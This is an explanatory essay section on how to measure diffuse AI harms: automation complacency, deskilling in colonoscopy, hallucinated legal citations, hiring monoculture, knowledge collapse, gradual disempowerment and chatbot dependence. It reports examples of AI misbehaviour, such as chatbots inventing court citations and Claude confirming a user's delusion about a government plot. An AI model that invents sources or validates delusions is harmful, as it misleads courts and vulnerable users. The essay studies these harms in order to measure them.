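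Recruiters were less attentive with the more accurate AI. They spent 19 seconds on each application with the 85% AI, compared with about 30 with the 75% AI and 20 with no AI. They followed the 85% AI's advice 74% of the time, compared with 53% for the 75% AI.

The effect on decisions was much smaller. Recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 74.4% with the 85% AI and 75.4% with the 75% AI. The one-point gap between the last two figures has a p-value of 0.52, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time. Dell'Acqua also scored decisions on a ten-point scale that took the recruiters' confidence into account. Recruiters with the 75% AI scored about 0.2 points higher than those with the 85% AI, with a p-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the controls.

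These figures give a rough estimate of how many of the AI's errors got through. The 85% AI was wrong on 15% of applications, and recruiters followed it on about half of those, or 7% of all applications. The 75% AI was wrong on 25% of applications, but recruiters followed its errors on only about 1% of all applications. Undetected errors were about five times as common with the more accurate AI. But recruiters with the 75% AI also overruled it when it was right on about 23% of applications, compared with 18% for the 85% AI, so the two effects nearly cancelled. The exact split is doubtful, since it would mean that people who were right 72% of the time on their own caught nearly all of the worse AI's mistakes. Still, the estimate shows a gap in the formula, which counts the tool's errors that people miss but not the errors people introduce by overruling it.

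Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the 85% AI would have done far better without a recruiter. Even the recruiters with the nearly perfect AI, who knew that it was right more than 99% of the time, went against it on about 15% of applications. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy between the two main groups would replicate, but he is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. The recruiters' instructions also differed in wording (one AI had performed "very well" and the other "well"), so it isn't clear what they were reacting to. The experiment therefore seems to be decent evidence that people pay less attention to a better tool, but weak evidence that they make worse decisions with it. Dell'Acqua's estimates put the recruiters with the better AI about two points ahead of those with none, although that gap could also be chance. Ethan Mollick's book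 *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, says instead that they did worse.

### Loss of skill

A faded skill can be harder to recover than lapsed attention because it may take months to rebuild. The best-known evidence that AI can erode professionals' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen as the camera moves.

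In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI routinely in late 2021. HMP Global Learning Network reports that the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or 60 fewer patients with a detected adenoma per 1,000 examined. The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the true effect could be minor or very large.

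Nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or go without it, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, raised this objection in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). Changes in patients' age and sex don't seem to explain the drop in adenoma detection. Age matters, since people aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, but the odds of finding one after exposure to AI were 31% lower when the researchers adjusted for age and sex, and about 27% lower in the raw data. A busier schedule, or a difference in which patients got a colonoscopy without AI, might still explain the drop.

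The timing also leaves some doubt about whether the doctors lost any skill. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* that the study ran from September 2021 to March 2022, so the doctors had used AI for a few months at most. That is a short time for experienced specialists to forget how to recognize an adenoma. They may have got used to on-screen alerts and searched less carefully without them. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, said the result surprised him and speculated that over-reliance was part of the cause (Fortune, 2025).

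How much a loss of skill among doctors matters to patients depends on how often the doctors work without the AI and how often it misses something. A clinic that always uses the AI could find more adenomas than it used to, even with less capable doctors, until the system fails. The AI's own error rate would be the same whether or not the doctors had lost any ability.

### Growing use

Court filings offer a test outside the clinic and the laboratory, because there are figures for how often chatbots invent legal citations and how often judges find them. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT and looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations. They used the default model for free users at the time, since people without a lawyer were likely to use it. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case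 did not exist or if the name and reference belonged to different cases.

For the errors that reached a judge, the usual source is a database that Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, started in 2025. The legal software firm Vaquill AI (2026) downloaded it in October and counted the American cases that involved lawyers:

| Year | Citations hallucinated by free ChatGPT models | US cases involving lawyers |
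|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 25% (GPT-3.5) | 4 |
| 2024 | 1.23% (GPT-4o, mid-year) | 14 |
| 2025 | 6.57% (GPT-5.1, late in the year) | 207 |
| 2026 | Not tested | 361 by October |

From 2023 to 2025 the number of cases grew about fiftyfold, while the hallucination rate fell by nearly three-quarters. If the cases were a constant share of the errors that lawyers missed, then the number of uses multiplied by the share of errors missed must have grown about 200-fold. Much of that growth surely came from greater use. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But the share of missed errors that were later discovered probably grew too, as judges learned what to look for and as Charlotin's database became well known enough for people to send him cases. We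 can't tell from these figures how much each cause contributed.

Liu and colleagues add two reasons why checking gets harder even when models improve. Newer models put more citations in each document, so the number of citations can grow faster than the number of filings. Newer models also cite more obscure cases. Half of the cases that GPT-3.5 cited were landmarks with more than 500 citations, while the median for one GPT-4o release was 105. An obscure case may suit the argument better, but a busy lawyer is less likely to notice if it is made up.

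More recently, however, the number of cases per quarter has fallen. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November, with 462 from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. With lawyers using AI at least as much as before, a falling count would mean that either the error rate or the share of errors that lawyers miss is falling faster than use is growing.

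Some of this decline may disappear as older cases are added to the database. The quarterly figures add up to 1,390 cases for 2026, which leaves 944 from earlier years. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 at the end of December 2025. About a quarter of the older cases therefore seem to have been added after 2025, and the latest quarters may well grow too. The fourth quarter is on course for about 200 cases, which would be a large drop even after a generous allowance for late additions.

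The type of error is also changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a federal appeals court, which observed in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Anyone with a legal database can check in a minute whether a case exists, but checking whether a real case supports the argument requires reading it. If models stop inventing cases before they stop misdescribing real ones, detected errors will fall faster than total errors.

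The count is also limited because *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) includes only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. It omits invented citations that nobody noticed and filings in which AI caused no trouble. We can't calculate a rate from the count without knowing the number of AI-assisted filings. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, is more pessimistic. Lee, an English barrister, knew of two or three British cases in February 2025 and expected better technology to solve the problem, but by October 2026 his list had 100 entries, some of them only suspected.

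Better checking tools could catch a larger share of errors without requiring people to pay more attention. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and asked GPT-5, which had access to legal databases, to find them. It caught 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score for catching errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55%, which implies that more than half of its warnings were wrong. A lawyer who gets that many false alarms may start ignoring the checker too.

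### Measuring people and tools together

The formula helps explain how a better tool could lead to worse results, but its terms are hard to measure and it leaves out people's own mistakes. It is often easier to compare what people achieve with the tool to what others achieve without it.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening did this on a large scale. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, 2026). Two radiologists read each mammogram in the group screened without AI. Lund University explains that in the other group, the AI scored each mammogram for risk, sent it to one or two radiologists depending on the score, and marked suspicious areas for them.

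The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. Some are new tumours, but others are cancers that both the AI and the radiologists missed, so this number is close to a direct count of undetected errors. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or roughly 82 and 93 cases. A difference of 11 could easily be chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse, and it did. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and that 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared in both groups. Interval cancers are the better test because the higher detection rate may partly reflect slow-growing cancers that would never have caused trouble.

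If the radiologists paid less attention because of the AI, the effect was too small to cancel its benefits. They also had fewer mammograms to read. The trial can't show whether they would do as well after ten years of reading with AI, or how well they would now read without it. The Polish study was an attempt to measure the latter effect in colonoscopy.

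## How can harm arise when each answer is acceptable?

People can come to harm even when no AI system gives a wrong answer. Suppose a hospital uses one system to write discharge letters, and a family doctor uses another to shorten incoming mail. The first puts medication changes at the end of each letter, as the hospital asked, and the second keeps only the first 200 words, as the doctor asked. When the hospital stops a patient's heart drug, the change appears in the last line of the letter, so the doctor never sees it and renews the prescription. Both systems did what their buyers wanted, and a test of either one alone would find no error.

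Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, studies accidents in which no component fails. She told MIT News that engineers learn to treat reliability and safety as the same thing. That was reasonable for simple electromechanical machines, because engineers could test them exhaustively and remove the design errors before use, so accidents came from failed parts and operators' mistakes. Nobody can test a large software system that thoroughly, and accidents increasingly come from "unsafe interactions among components that have not failed". In her book *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), she treats safety as a property of the whole system and argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

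Reliability isn't necessary for safety because other parts of a system can make up for an unreliable one. A court whose clerk looks up every citation can tolerate a chatbot that invents some of them. But reliability still helps, because a chatbot that invents fewer citations leaves fewer for the clerk to catch. *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, by a reliability engineer with over 30 years' experience, accepts that a system can have one without the other but insists that the two are related.

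Researchers who measure the ethical qualities of AI mostly measure individual parts of a system. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of qualities such as fairness and privacy from 257 papers. The model was assessed by 57.3% of the measures, its output by 42.6%, and the interaction between users and outputs by 25.4% (some measures fell into more than one group). Few measures took account of interactions across the whole system. The search for papers ended in early 2024, so the balance may have shifted since.

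### Effects that pass between people

Statisticians call it *interference* when one person's exposure changes another person's outcome. Interference makes individual effects a poor guide to the total effect.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job and the employer will interview ten of them. One applicant who uses a chatbot to improve a cover letter, while nobody else does, raises their chance of an interview from 10% to 15%. Multiplying that gain by 100 applicants gives five extra interviews. But if everyone uses the chatbot, the employer still interviews ten people, and each applicant's chance is 10% again. For any one applicant, the change from a world where nobody uses the chatbot to one where everybody does is

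total effect = effect of own use + effect of others' use

which here is 5 − 5 = 0 percentage points. Every letter may be accurate and well written. An experiment that gave the chatbot to a few applicants would measure the gain of 5 points and miss the loss, most of which would fall in tiny amounts on people outside the experiment.

The effect on others can also be positive. If a programmer uses a chatbot to write clearer instructions for a shared tool, ten colleagues who never use the chatbot may save an hour each. Adding up the effects on individual users can therefore make a deployment look better or worse than it is.

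### One model for ten employers

Harm also depends on how errors are distributed among applicants. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. That makes 10,000 decisions and 1,000 wrongful rejections.

In this example, 1,000 qualified people apply to the same ten employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the employers' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If all ten use one model that always gives the same verdict on a person, they all reject the same 100 people, who then have nowhere left to apply. The error rate per decision is 10% in both cases.

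If even one of the ten employers makes its own independent errors instead of sharing the model, the share of people rejected by all ten falls from 10% to 1%. If five do, it falls to one in a million. This helps only if the independent employers have jobs to fill.

Researchers call rejection by every employer *systemic exclusion*. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) describes how Kyle Behm learned, after many rejections, that all the firms he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm. The algorithm had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

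The best evidence from real hiring comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study of decisions by software from one vendor, pymetrics. Among applicants who applied to ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would produce. Some of those people may have been unsuitable for all ten jobs, so the software wrongly shut out at most 4%. When the researchers simulated every applicant applying to every position, every applicant was recommended by at least one of the vendor's models. The exclusion therefore depended partly on where people applied, though few job-seekers can apply everywhere.

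If employers fill the same number of jobs either way, somebody else gets the job an excluded applicant would have had. The total number of people out of work need not change, but one person may be jobless for a year instead of twelve people for a month each. Employers may also hire worse staff.

### When the more accurate tool produces worse hires

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of hiring even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both firms use the algorithm, they get the same list with the same errors, whereas their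 own evaluators would make independent errors.

A simplified case shows how this result arises. Suppose the pool has one outstanding candidate among many ordinary ones. A human evaluator ranks the outstanding candidate first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 70% of the time. When either one doesn't rank this candidate first, it ranks the candidate too low for anyone to hire.

| Tools the firms use | Each firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate | Chance that one of them does |
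|---|---|---|
| Both use people | 37.5% | 75% |
| One uses people, one the algorithm | 32.5% with people, 52.5% with the algorithm | 85% |
| Both use the algorithm | 35% | 70% |

Each firm has a better chance with the algorithm, whether its rival uses people (52.5% against 37.5%) or the algorithm (35% against 32.5%). Both therefore adopt it, and each ends up with a 35% chance instead of the 37.5% it had when both used people. When the firms use separate evaluators, the second firm may spot a candidate whom the first one missed. When they share a list, the second firm gets the algorithm's next choice. This is also a case of interference, because a firm that switches to the algorithm lowers its rival's chances.

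The effect depends on how accurate the algorithm is. In this example, if the algorithm were right 80% of the time, the firms would do better by sharing it than by using people. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved only that, under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which an algorithm more accurate than people makes both firms worse off.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; Jon Kleinberg wrote the 2021 paper) shows that when each firm chooses its advice selfishly, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable total, for any number of firms and sources of advice. In the example above, the firms achieve 70% when the best available combination would achieve 85%, a much smaller loss than this limit allows. The theorem assumes that the advice is more likely to put any two candidates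 in the right order than in the wrong one. The guarantee weakens as advice departs from this condition, and it disappears if the departure is unlimited. It also covers only the value of the people hired, so it does not protect a qualified person whom every firm turns away.

### Do different language models make different errors?

Employers may not avoid the problem by buying from different AI companies, because different models can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models and measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question that both had got wrong. On one set of questions, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

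Pairs of more accurate models agreed on errors more often, even when they came from different companies. On the first set of questions, accuracy mattered more than having the same maker. But the random baseline probably exaggerates how alike the models are because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Students who sit the same exam also tend to choose the same wrong answers. A comparison with people would show how much of the agreement is specific to language models.

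Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real résumés. If 20 firms each interview a random quarter of the applicants, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants get no interview. When the firms used a mix of language models to choose their quarter, about 20% got no interview. If all 20 used one model for the same job description, they would all interview the same people and leave out 75%. Some of the excluded applicants were poor fits for the job, so rejecting them was correct.

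Monoculture also had some benefits in the same simulations. When each firm had one vacancy and kept making offers until it filled it, sharing a single model helped the applicants who found jobs get employers they preferred, because the same strong candidates received several offers. A shared model also reduced the advantage of applying widely. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only about twice as likely when firms shared a model. Firms hired the best people when each used a recent model from a different company. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of models chosen at random, but in that simulation their greater accuracy outweighed the lack of variety.

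Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, found a similar trade-off in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. They had ten models choose repeatedly between two made-up job applicants, before and after post-training. After post-training, the models gave more weight to skills and experience. Their choices also became more alike, and the share of applicants whom at least nine of the ten models usually rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%.

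That increase may be mostly an improvement. Each applicant faced one rival, so ten perfect models would all reject the weaker applicant of each pair, and the exclusion rate would be about 50%. A high exclusion rate is harmful only to the extent that the rejections are wrong. The results on age are more worrying, because Bone and colleagues changed only the graduation date on each profile. After post-training, the older versions had an exclusion rate of 20.1% and the younger ones 14.5%. The models were all small enough to run on one chip and saw only brief profiles, so the gap may differ in size in real hiring.

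### Better stories that are more alike

Variety can also fall without any decision being wrong. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, 2024) compared short stories by people who could get ideas from a language model with stories by people who could not. Readers rated the AI-assisted stories higher on average, but those stories were more similar to one another.

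Later research on other tasks suggests a similar loss of variety. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) summarises a study by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) in which essays by people who used ChatGPT were much more similar across writers. Wenger and Kenett (2025), whom Kim and colleagues quote, found that different language models' responses to creative tasks are much more alike than people's are. Using several models may therefore restore less of the lost variety than one would hope.

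A score for a single story can't measure this loss of variety, because similarity is a relation between stories. A set of 1,000 stories has 1,000 individual ratings but 499,500 pairs to compare. Someone who reads only one story loses nothing if the other 999 are like it, and benefits if that story is better written.

The loss matters more to someone who will use only the best of many attempts, such as a publisher or a research funder. Suppose the quality of 1,000 proposals follows a bell curve. The best one will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If AI raises the average by half a standard deviation but narrows the spread by a fifth, the best proposal will be about 0.5 + 0.8 × 3.2 = 3.1 of the old standard deviations above the old mean, which is slightly worse than before even though the average has improved. The changes in average and spread are invented for this example. Stories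 or proposals can also become more alike in content without becoming more alike in quality, and then the best would improve along with the average.

### Good advice and shared knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues model a slower loss, in which advice that helps individuals leaves their community with less knowledge to share. They distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, which is useful to everyone, from specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, which applies to a single case. People who study a problem acquire both at once. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug fixes their own software and may also post the solution on a forum such as Stack Overflow, where it will help thousands of others. Almost all of the programmer's own benefit comes from the fix.

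In the model, AI gives advice about the specific case, so people have less reason to work the problem out themselves. Each person makes at least as good a decision as before, given what the community already knows, but adds less to its future knowledge.

General knowledge needs constant renewal because the world changes. The model measures its stock by a number X, the precision with which the community knows the current facts, and updates it each period by the rule

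next X = 1 / (Σ² + 1/(X + c))

Here c is the amount that people's learning adds to the stock, which depends on their effort and on how well they share results, and Σ² is the uncertainty that change in the world adds. If Σ² is 0.1 and the stock is 5, the community has to add 5 units each period to keep the stock at 5, because 1/(0.1 + 1/10) = 5. If AI advice halves that contribution to 2.5, the stock drops to about 4.3 after one period and eventually settles near 3.9.

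In the full model it would fall further. Personal information is worth more to someone who understands the subject, so a smaller stock of general knowledge gives people even less reason to learn. Whether this feedback leads to collapse depends on how strongly effort responds to reward. The critical elasticity is 4, at which a 1% fall in the reward for extra learning cuts effort by about 4%.

If effort responds less strongly than that, knowledge declines as AI advice improves but settles above zero. If it responds more strongly, there is a tipping point. Communities that start above it keep a high stock of knowledge, while those that start below it drift towards none. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy every community ends in what Acemoglu and colleagues call knowledge collapse. Average welfare can rise at first as the advice becomes more accurate but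 eventually falls, while a statistic that tracked only accuracy would improve throughout.

Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary of the model, describes the drastic policy that follows from it: a temporary moratorium on such AI to rebuild knowledge, then a permanent cap on its accuracy. It also mentions gentler options, such as better ways of sharing what people learn, which always help in the model.

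The case for collapse depends heavily on assuming that specific advice is worthless without general knowledge, and that AI does not supply that knowledge. In practice, a chatbot can both explain how a disease works and suggest what a patient might do about it. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a version in which AI also helps people pool general knowledge, and the results still hold as long as that help does not grow too quickly as the advice becomes more accurate. In another version, AI makes its own discoveries, as it can in fields such as formal proof, where a computer can check the answer. Knowledge then never falls to zero, though better advice still lowers it. But the rate of AI discovery stays fixed in that version while the advice improves. If both improve together, the stock of knowledge could rise or fall.

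Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's cohorts are identical, live for one period and never overlap. Real communities have knowledgeable older members who can teach others, and Robbins argues that including them would change the results on stability. That seems plausible for a profession with long careers, although experts eventually retire, and their replacements would have grown up with the AI.

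Nobody has shown that people's effort is anywhere near as responsive as the collapse requires. Effort is probably less responsive in medicine, where doctors must complete years of training whatever tools they have. The model is more convincing as an explanation of how accurate advice could erode shared knowledge than as a forecast that such advice will destroy it.

Shared knowledge may also suffer if everyone relies on one source. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares AI systems that each learn from one community or topic with a single global system. In the paper's model, replacing the specialised systems with the global one worsens people's learning on at least one subject.

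### Gradual disempowerment and accumulating harm

The broadest version of the argument applies to whole societies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and government through ordinary competition, without any AI system seizing power or making a sudden leap in ability.

A firm that replaces an accountant with a cheaper and more careful AI has made a sensible choice, and rivals that refuse may go out of business. But institutions serve people partly because they need people. A government that lives on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens employed, healthy and reasonably content. If AI does most of the work and AI companies pay most of the tax, that reason weakens. Citizens can still vote, but the companies have more money to influence elections and laws, and may use it to speed up the change. *Why do we need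 social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the political end point as a state that AI runs effectively but in which people have little say.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's accumulative account of AI risk (2025) puts more weight on damage. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes such risks as less severe disruptions that gradually weaken a society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. In Jedlička's summary, Kasirzadeh's disruptions include manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic instability and violations of rights. For example, a forged recording of a regulator announcing that a bank has failed would do little harm if people believed the official denial. After years of forgeries, they might withdraw their money before listening to the denial.

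Safety statistics are more relevant to Kasirzadeh's account than to Kulveit's. A lower rate of manipulative answers or successful attacks would slow the accumulation of damage that Kasirzadeh describes. It would do little about the disempowerment that Kulveit describes, which can happen through a series of useful services, each better than the one it replaces.

Both accounts are vague about quantities. "Human influence" has no agreed unit, and it isn't obvious what would count as losing it. If an AI votes a pensioner's shares as the pensioner would have wished, people would disagree about whether the pensioner still has influence. To make either account testable, someone would have to choose a quantity, such as the share of public revenue that comes from wages, and predict how government changes as it falls. Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a rough comparison. They range from dictatorships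 to Norway, which had strong democratic institutions before it found oil and has kept them. But Norway still needs its workers, so it tests only part of the argument.

Jedlička's main objection is that both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow or reverse the trend. People who lose jobs or status tend to organise. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on the use of AI. Governments also differ, and Jedlička doubts that the United States, the European Union and China would all follow the same path to a permanent, worldwide loss of control.

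The prospect of resistance is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is likely by default, but resistance may rely on the power that people stand to lose. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, as employers needed the screenwriters. A workforce that AI could replace overnight would not have that leverage. Jedlička also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance would therefore be most effective early, while employers and governments still depend on people, and it is hard to know whether people would organise before they had lost much. *Gradual Disempowerment* itself allows that societies could avoid the outcome by anticipating it and strengthening human influence.

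The evidence for the feedback loops is weak. The argument requires AI to shift economic power away from most people, that power to turn into political influence, and the influence to speed up the shift. Each step is plausible, and the second has many precedents, but nobody has estimated the strength of the whole loop for AI. If each round of change produces another half as large, the total is only twice the first round (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). If each round is a little larger than the last, the change keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Kulveit and Kasirzadeh have described how such a process could work, but forecasting it would require at least a rough estimate of the ratio between successive rounds.

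## Have dependence and institutional change been measured?

Nobody has estimated how strong the feedback behind gradual disempowerment is. When people call effects on whole institutions "unmeasurable", they can mean any of three different situations, each with its own remedy.

Sometimes an effect is unmeasured because nobody has tried to measure it. For example, if no one knows how many hours a country's court clerks spend on AI-written filings, researchers could find out by surveying the clerks.

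Sometimes people can see a change but have no unexposed group to compare with. If every pupil in a country gets a chatbot in the same month and essay marks then rise, the cause could be the chatbot, an easier exam or more generous marking. Nobody knows the *counterfactual*, the marks pupils would have had without the chatbot. If half the schools had started a year later, their marks during that year would have given a good estimate.

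Sometimes an effect becomes clear only when it is hard to reverse. David Collingridge described this problem, now known as *Collingridge's dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology but can't foresee its harm. By the time they see the harm, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. A hospital that stops teaching radiologists to read scans without AI might discover in 15 years that it needs the skill, after everyone who could teach it has retired.

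The same effect can move from one situation to another as a technology spreads. Suppose a study compares users of a tool with non-users. If N people take part and a share x of them use the tool, the uncertainty in the difference between the two groups' averages is

standard error = σ / √(N × x × (1 − x))

where σ is the spread of the outcome within each group. The standard error is smallest when half the people use the tool. At 98% use it is 3.6 times as large, so the study needs about 13 times as many people for the same precision.

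A Banque de France survey by Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67% of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI at the start of 2026. At that share, the standard error of a comparison between users and non-users is only 6% larger than it would be with an even split, so France still has plenty of non-users to compare with. But firms chose for themselves whether to use AI. In the same survey, 38% of firms named a lack of use cases as the main obstacle to using it more. If many of the non-users had little to gain from AI, their staffing might have developed differently from that of users anyway.

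### Personal dependence

Anthropic has looked for signs of dependence in real conversations. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude models classify 1.5 million consumer conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, adopt moral judgments that are not their own, or act against their values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the person did next.

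About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) showed severe potential for false beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a user's delusion about a government plot. In 0.048%, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, and some of them ended relationships or sent confrontational messages because of it.

The rates varied by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. If software development's share of the traffic grew, the overall rate would fall even if the rate within each subject stayed the same.

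Sharma and colleagues also rated reliance directly. In the severe cases, people consulted Claude about nearly everything, including whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance involved people with no other working source of support.

These figures show that a company can look for dependence in its own data. But because of privacy restrictions, the classifier analysed each conversation separately, so it can miss dependence that develops over many of them. Regret also appears in the data only if the person returns to the same chat to express it. Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases of distorted moral judgment, but warn against concluding that there were none.

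Among more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with moderate or severe potential rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects can't be the whole explanation. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. Suppose 100 people each rate a chat, 50 of them because the model made a basic mistake, and the only worrying chats are five of the other 50. If a better model stops making basic mistakes and those 50 people stop leaving ratings, the worrying share doubles from 5% to 10% with no increase in the number of worrying chats.

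Users' approval can't replace such a classifier. People gave a thumbs-up more often than average both to conversations with moderate or severe potential and to conversations in which they had apparently adopted a false belief.

To find out whether chatbots make people dependent, researchers need to follow the same people over time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a randomised trial by OpenAI and MIT, followed about 1,000 people for four weeks. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined text or one of two voices with personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use.

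The trial can show whether one kind of chatbot use is worse than another. Personal conversations, for instance, left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones. But all nine groups used ChatGPT, and without a group that didn't, the trial can't show whether using it is worse than not using it. People who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent by the end, but they had chosen how much to use it, and lonely people may have more time to talk to a chatbot.

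An earlier experiment, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), did have a control group. People who talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week became less lonely, but so did the control group. The researchers suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. Without the control group, they might have credited the chatbot with the whole improvement. Chatbot users still reported less loneliness than the control group on most days, which is decent evidence of short-term relief. A week is too short to show whether people who get that relief every day for years stop calling their friends.

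*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, though about 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. A single survey can't distinguish young people who became lonely because of a chatbot from those who turned to one because they were lonely.

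The link between use and loneliness may also depend on who is in the sample. In *Chatbot Companionship*, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2024) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness. Neuroticism, the size of people's social networks and problematic use were better predictors.

Personal dependence can be measured. Two-thirds of the young people in Gallup's survey had never used an AI companion, so researchers could still recruit a large comparison group, though the longer they wait, the more unusual the remaining non-users are likely to be. Researchers could also take a group of users and ask a randomly chosen half to stop for three months.

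### Reliance on a few suppliers

One way to measure how much people rely on a service is to see what happens when they lose access to it. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for about four weeks. Neighbouring countries kept access, so they could serve as a comparison group.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

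effect = (change in Italy) − (change elsewhere)

If output fell from 100 to 45 in Italy and from 100 to 95 elsewhere, the estimated effect would be −55 − (−5) = −50. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a fall of about 50% in the first two business days. Output then recovered, while Italians used more tools for bypassing internet blocks.

The recovery is hard to interpret. Programmers may have gone back to working as they had a few months earlier, which would suggest that they hardly depended on ChatGPT, or they may have regained access to it through those tools, which would suggest that they depended on it a lot. The ban also came only four months after ChatGPT's release, when few people had had time to forget how to work without it. A similar ban today might have a much larger effect, or a smaller one because people could switch to another company's model.

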